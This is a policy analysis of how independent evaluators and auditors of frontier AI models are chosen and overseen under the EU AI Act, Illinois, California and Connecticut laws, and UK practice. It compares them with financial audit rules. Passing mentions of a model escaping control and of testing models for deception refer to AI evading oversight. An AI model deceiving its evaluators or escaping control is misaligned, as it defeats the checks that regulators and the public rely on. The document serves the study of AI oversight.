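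A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but applying this test strictly could exclude many people with recent experience. METR, for example, has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI in the past year. The Commission may have to choose between evaluators who know the developers' systems well and researchers who are more independent but need longer to learn them.

Accounts of the first four months of enforcement describe requests for information but mention no evaluations under Article 92. The requests could lead to an evaluation, since insufficient answers are one of the two grounds for it.

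Staffing may limit how often the AI Office uses this power. In 2025 the chapter's drafters called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also recommended that the office offer higher pay and hire faster, as the UK AI Security Institute does. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain later judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was hiring more staff when enforcement began.

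The AI Office can also draw on the scientific panel's 60 independent experts. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. With this help, the Office should be able to check a few important results, but probably not repeat every developer's evaluations.

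### Comparison with the audit rules

The EU rules involve two kinds of evaluator, one that resembles a company's specialist and one that resembles an auditor's specialist. The same organisation could do both jobs.

| Question | Auditor's specialist under ISA 620 | External evaluator under the Code | Expert under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The auditor | The developer | The Commission |
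| Who judges its competence? | The auditor | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | The Commission |
| What is the test of objectivity? | Whether safeguards can reduce any threats to an acceptable level | No dependence on the developer and no control by it | Independence from developers, including a check of recent contracts |
| What if nobody suitable is available? | The auditor finds other evidence or may have to modify the opinion | The developer may release the model after allowing for the uncertainty | The AI Office can do the tests itself |

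The Code's definition of independence looks stricter than the audit rules because it makes no allowance for safeguards that reduce financial dependence. But the developer chooses the evaluator, decides whether it meets the definition, and has an interest in finding that it does. The AI Office should therefore make its own judgement of the evaluator's independence, as an auditor does with a company's specialist.

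The last row of the table matters most. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must tell readers so, even if good specialists are scarce. A developer in the same position decides for itself whether it has enough evidence to proceed, and the AI Office may not learn of the decision until the day of the release. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim version without delay.

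### The argument over the exceptions

Developers have good reasons to want some flexibility. External testing takes staff time and risks leaks, and a model may change so much during 20 days of testing that the results no longer apply to the version on sale. Under the Code, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and developers need not repeat assessments that are still valid. The Code also allows new methods that work as well or better, which is useful because the field has few settled methods.

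The shortage of evaluators is another reason for the Code's exception for failed searches. Without it, a developer could have to delay a fairly safe model because every competent evaluator was busy, or hire an incompetent one to meet the requirement. An incompetent evaluator's report could be worse than none if it gave an overseer false confidence.

According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, an early draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release and suggested that the AI Office might do some of it. The think tank interface argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified evaluator. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, so that developers would trust them with secrets and new firms would have a reason to enter the market.

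The final Code adopted much of this proposal. External evaluation is the default, and the Code's 20 business days match the proposed four weeks. But the Code added the exception for similar models, made the public call an example instead of a requirement, and left out accreditation. Accreditation would have let someone other than the developer decide who is competent, which a longer search cannot do.

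The industry has also objected to the draft rules on the regulator's own tests. In April 2026 CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, argued that the draft needed "significant improvements" (*Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, welcomed the draft (Uuk, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026).

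The scope of the exceptions will depend largely on what the AI Office accepts. Whenever a developer says it could not find an evaluator, the Office could ask for the text of its call for evaluators, the terms it offered and the names of those who replied, and then phone a few of them. To check a claim that a model is similar to an older one, the Office could run the quick tests itself and add a test of deception. Both checks would take far fewer people than a full evaluation, and developers who expected them would have less reason to apply an exception too broadly.

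## Illinois and California: auditors and verifiers defined by statute

In the European Union, developers that follow the code of practice hire outsiders to test their models. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire outsiders to check whether the developers obey the law and follow their own safety plans. California will designate organisations that it considers competent to assess AI, but developers will not have to use them.

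### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on transparency and incident reporting for AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add an independent audit requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

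From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control.

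The developer must also hire an auditor every year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm could therefore lead the audit and bring in AI specialists, much as financial auditors bring in petroleum engineers. Given KPMG's experience with Miller Energy, an official who reads an Illinois audit should ask who decided what the specialists would examine. The official will know whom to ask, because the report must list everyone involved and carry the lead auditor's signature.

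Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a large consulting contract or free use of the developer's models might not. The law lets a developer replace an auditor who wrote an unfavourable report. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, which may reveal ties that the law does not prohibit.

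No official approves the auditor in advance, and the law sets no penalty for a careless auditor. If a developer hired an incompetent one, the state's attorney general could argue that the developer had failed to have the required audit. The maximum fine for the developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

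Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers for others to inspect later. The law does not name anyone to settle disagreements about what is reasonably necessary.

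### Compliance and safety

The Illinois audit is mainly a check on compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Section 10 lists ten subjects for the framework, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from internal use, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds.

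Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that breaks into more than half of a set of practice networks, and its new model breaks into 45%. The auditor can correctly report that the developer kept its promise, even if most experts would have set the threshold at 10%. TÜV SÜD similarly passed the Brumadinho dam despite its thin safety margin, because it used a minimum factor of safety of 1.05.

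Besides the framework, the audit covers Section 10's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has to compare the developer's public claims with its internal evidence. A developer that calls a model low-risk when its own tests suggest otherwise could fail the audit. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Illinois requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but it does not require outside testing of the models. A developer whose framework promises outside tests only "where useful" can comply without commissioning many. A clean audit is therefore evidence that the developer did what it promised, but an overseer needs other evidence that the promises were adequate.

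### Who receives the Illinois report

The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

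Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions in their version too. Another provision exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, but did not give officials an express right to demand one. The developer must keep the full report while a model is in use and for five years afterward, so it should still exist if the attorney general sues.

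The law does not mention giving the audit to the board, though it requires developers to share concerns from their anonymous internal reporting channel with officers and directors every quarter. Directors should ask for the unredacted audit, because under Delaware law a director who never relied on a report cannot use it as a defence.

### What designation shows in California

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency will consider whether they have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may pay IVOs at market rates,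 provided the payment does not depend on the result.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Under the law, designation criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system.

Designation is a credential, one of the five kinds of evidence that Goldman thought a novice could use. An overseer will know from it that a state agency has looked at the IVO's staff, methods and interests. But the law does not require the agency to test whether the methods work, or to limit a designation to one field. An IVO that specialises in hiring software could have the same status as one that tests whether AI systems help with biological weapons. Designation also does not show how much time and access an IVO had for a particular assessment, so it is not evidence of capability as the audit rules use the term.

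Suppose half of the applicants detect 90% of dangerous models and the other half detect 50%. Under the assumptions of the earlier invented example, a clean report from a randomly chosen applicant lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 7.3%. If the agency reviews the applicants' documents and approves 80% of the better applicants and 40% of the weaker ones, a clean report from a randomly chosen IVO lowers the chance to 5.8%. But developers do not choose at random, and a third of the IVOs would still be weak. A clean report from one of those lowers the chance only to 11.6%.

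Legislators had considered giving verification much more legal force. According to an official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one earlier draft would have let private organisations certify models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so the court can still consider who chose the auditor and what the auditor examined.

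The definition of an audit also became narrower. An earlier draft included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If the register uses SB 813's definition of an audit, an evaluator that only tests models may not need to register. Registered auditors must avoid interests that could impair their objectivity and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have made them wait 12 months before joining the company.

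The official summary of AB 1405 mentions no competence test for auditors. Registration mainly makes auditors easier to identify and hold to account, because the public can report misconduct and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the rules, in which case the state's accountancy board investigates complaints.

### Verification as evidence in Connecticut

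Kalkar and colleagues note that companies in a Connecticut pilot can gain "evidentiary support" in civil cases if an IVO verifies their models. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), also known as HB 5222, lets a company use the verification only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for a risk that the state approved the IVO to verify. The company cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make the corrections the IVO required.

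A judge or jury in such a case becomes an overseer. The injured person can bring a rival expert, so the court, unlike most regulators and boards, can hear the kind of argument between experts that Goldman thought a novice could learn from.

| Status | Who checks the evaluator's qualifications? | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor under Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Yes, if they are large enough |
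| IVO under California's SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency | No |
| Registered auditor under California's AB 1405 | The agency records them, but the official summary mentions no test | Only for a covered AI audit |
| IVO in Connecticut's pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection | No |

### The case against the current design

Kalkar and colleagues argue that governments are creating demand for independent evaluators before building the institutions to supervise them. There are few qualified evaluators, and many share professional and social circles with developers' staff, so they may also share assumptions about which risks matter, even without financial ties. Designating more IVOs from the same circle would add less protection than their number suggests.

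Kalkar and colleagues compare developers paying their evaluators to banks paying agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages, which then lost much of their value. The government had designated these agencies, but that did not protect investors from the agencies' conflict of interest. California's IVOs could face the same pressure, since the companies they assess may choose and pay them.

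Developers also control access to information, so an auditor can have legal authority over one organisation and still need data from another. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data from its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete, credible and timely data, which hampered later audits.

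These criticisms also have limits. Several members of the team work for evaluation organisations that could gain from a larger market. The team wants IVOs to examine everyday uses such as tutoring and hiring as well as catastrophic risks. This would help overseers in those fields but would spread a small pool of evaluators more thinly.

### Proposed remedies

Kalkar and colleagues would separate payment from control by making developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund. An independent administrator would choose an IVO for each assessment and pay it as it completed agreed stages of the work. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose the replacement. A protected reserve would pay for replication and retesting, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

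Such a fund would have removed Vale's power to replace engineers who refused to certify its dam. It has less precedent than the proposal's comparisons suggest. American companies pay fees to support the PCAOB, and drug companies pay fees towards reviews by the Food and Drug Administration, but both bodies are public-interest overseers, and listed companies still hire their own auditors. The administrator of an AI fund would have the harder job of assigning private evaluators, perhaps from only two or three qualified candidates.

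Kalkar and colleagues propose a binding arbitrator for disputes over access. The IVO would write a plan before testing, setting out its question, its methods and the information it needed. The body that designates IVOs would check that the requests were proportionate. The developer could offer an alternative, and the arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough. This would fill a gap in the Illinois law, but the arbitrator would need a short deadline. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a slow ruling could arrive after the model it concerned was already in use.

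The arbitrator might still fail to get the information, because it may not exist or the developer may refuse to hand it over. The IVO should then be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, and list what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. Apollo did something similar when it declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. This would prevent a developer from turning missing information into a clean report, but the developer could still release the model unless a regulator or its own rules required a positive finding first.

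Kalkar and colleagues also suggest proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. Testers sometimes slip samples with known answers into a laboratory's routine work, so staff cannot tell which samples are tests. AI evaluators could similarly receive models with planted faults. If they had to find at least eight faults out of ten, about 93% of evaluators that detect 90% of faults would pass, compared with 5% of those that detect 50%. If California designated only applicants who passed, a clean report from a random IVO in the earlier example would lower the chance of danger to 3.1%, compared with 5.8% if California chose IVOs by reviewing documents.

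The planted faults would have to resemble real ones for this to work. Evaluators could also do worse on unfamiliar faults, as Goyal, Cen and Ho's automated auditors did, so the designating body should change the planted faults regularly. It could also inspect a sample of each IVO's real assessments, including some chosen at random, as the PCAOB does with financial audits.

### Skilled person reviews in Britain

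Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a firm to undergo a review by an independent expert, called a "skilled person". According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the FCA or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases.

A reviewer the FCA appoints is similar to an auditor's own specialist, even though someone else pays the reviewer. If the firm appoints the reviewer, the FCA has more reason to check the reviewer's objectivity. In either case, the firm cannot avoid scrutiny by declining to commission a report.

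The Illinois law gives officials no express power to order an extra review. A regulator with that power could have responded to the attack on Hugging Face by requiring a review of OpenAI's safeguards, a subject that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded. Legislators would have to define what justifies a review, so that officials could not order one to punish a company. The regulator would also need enough expertise to ask the right questions.

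### The case for a private market

Supporters of IVOs want an alternative to relying only on developers' reports about their own safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. A government inspectorate could also provide one. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries, including nuclear power and meat production, have on-site inspections. But private organisations can usually pay AI experts more and hire them faster than a government can.

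A market could also produce a wider range of methods. In Connecticut's pilot, up to five IVOs will propose their own definitions of acceptable risk, ways to measure it, and targets to meet. The state can compare their results before it writes permanent rules. Because the IVOs must propose their targets when they apply, they cannot quietly lower one after seeing a model's score. They would also have a reputation to protect, because the state can revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and a serious flaw in the IVO's methods was the cause.

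Competition among IVOs helps overseers only if the buyer wants an accurate report. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to want one, while a developer about to release a model may prefer a quick and favourable one. A pooled fund could keep the benefits of competition by making IVOs compete for the fund administrator's approval instead of the developer's.

### The federal proposals

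No federal proposal to regulate advanced AI had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three that would each let the government block dangerous models. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have required assessments by licensed IVOs every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

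None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a federal law could still replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of compliance with its own law if the federal law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter, and meets similar conditions on incident reporting and catastrophic risk.
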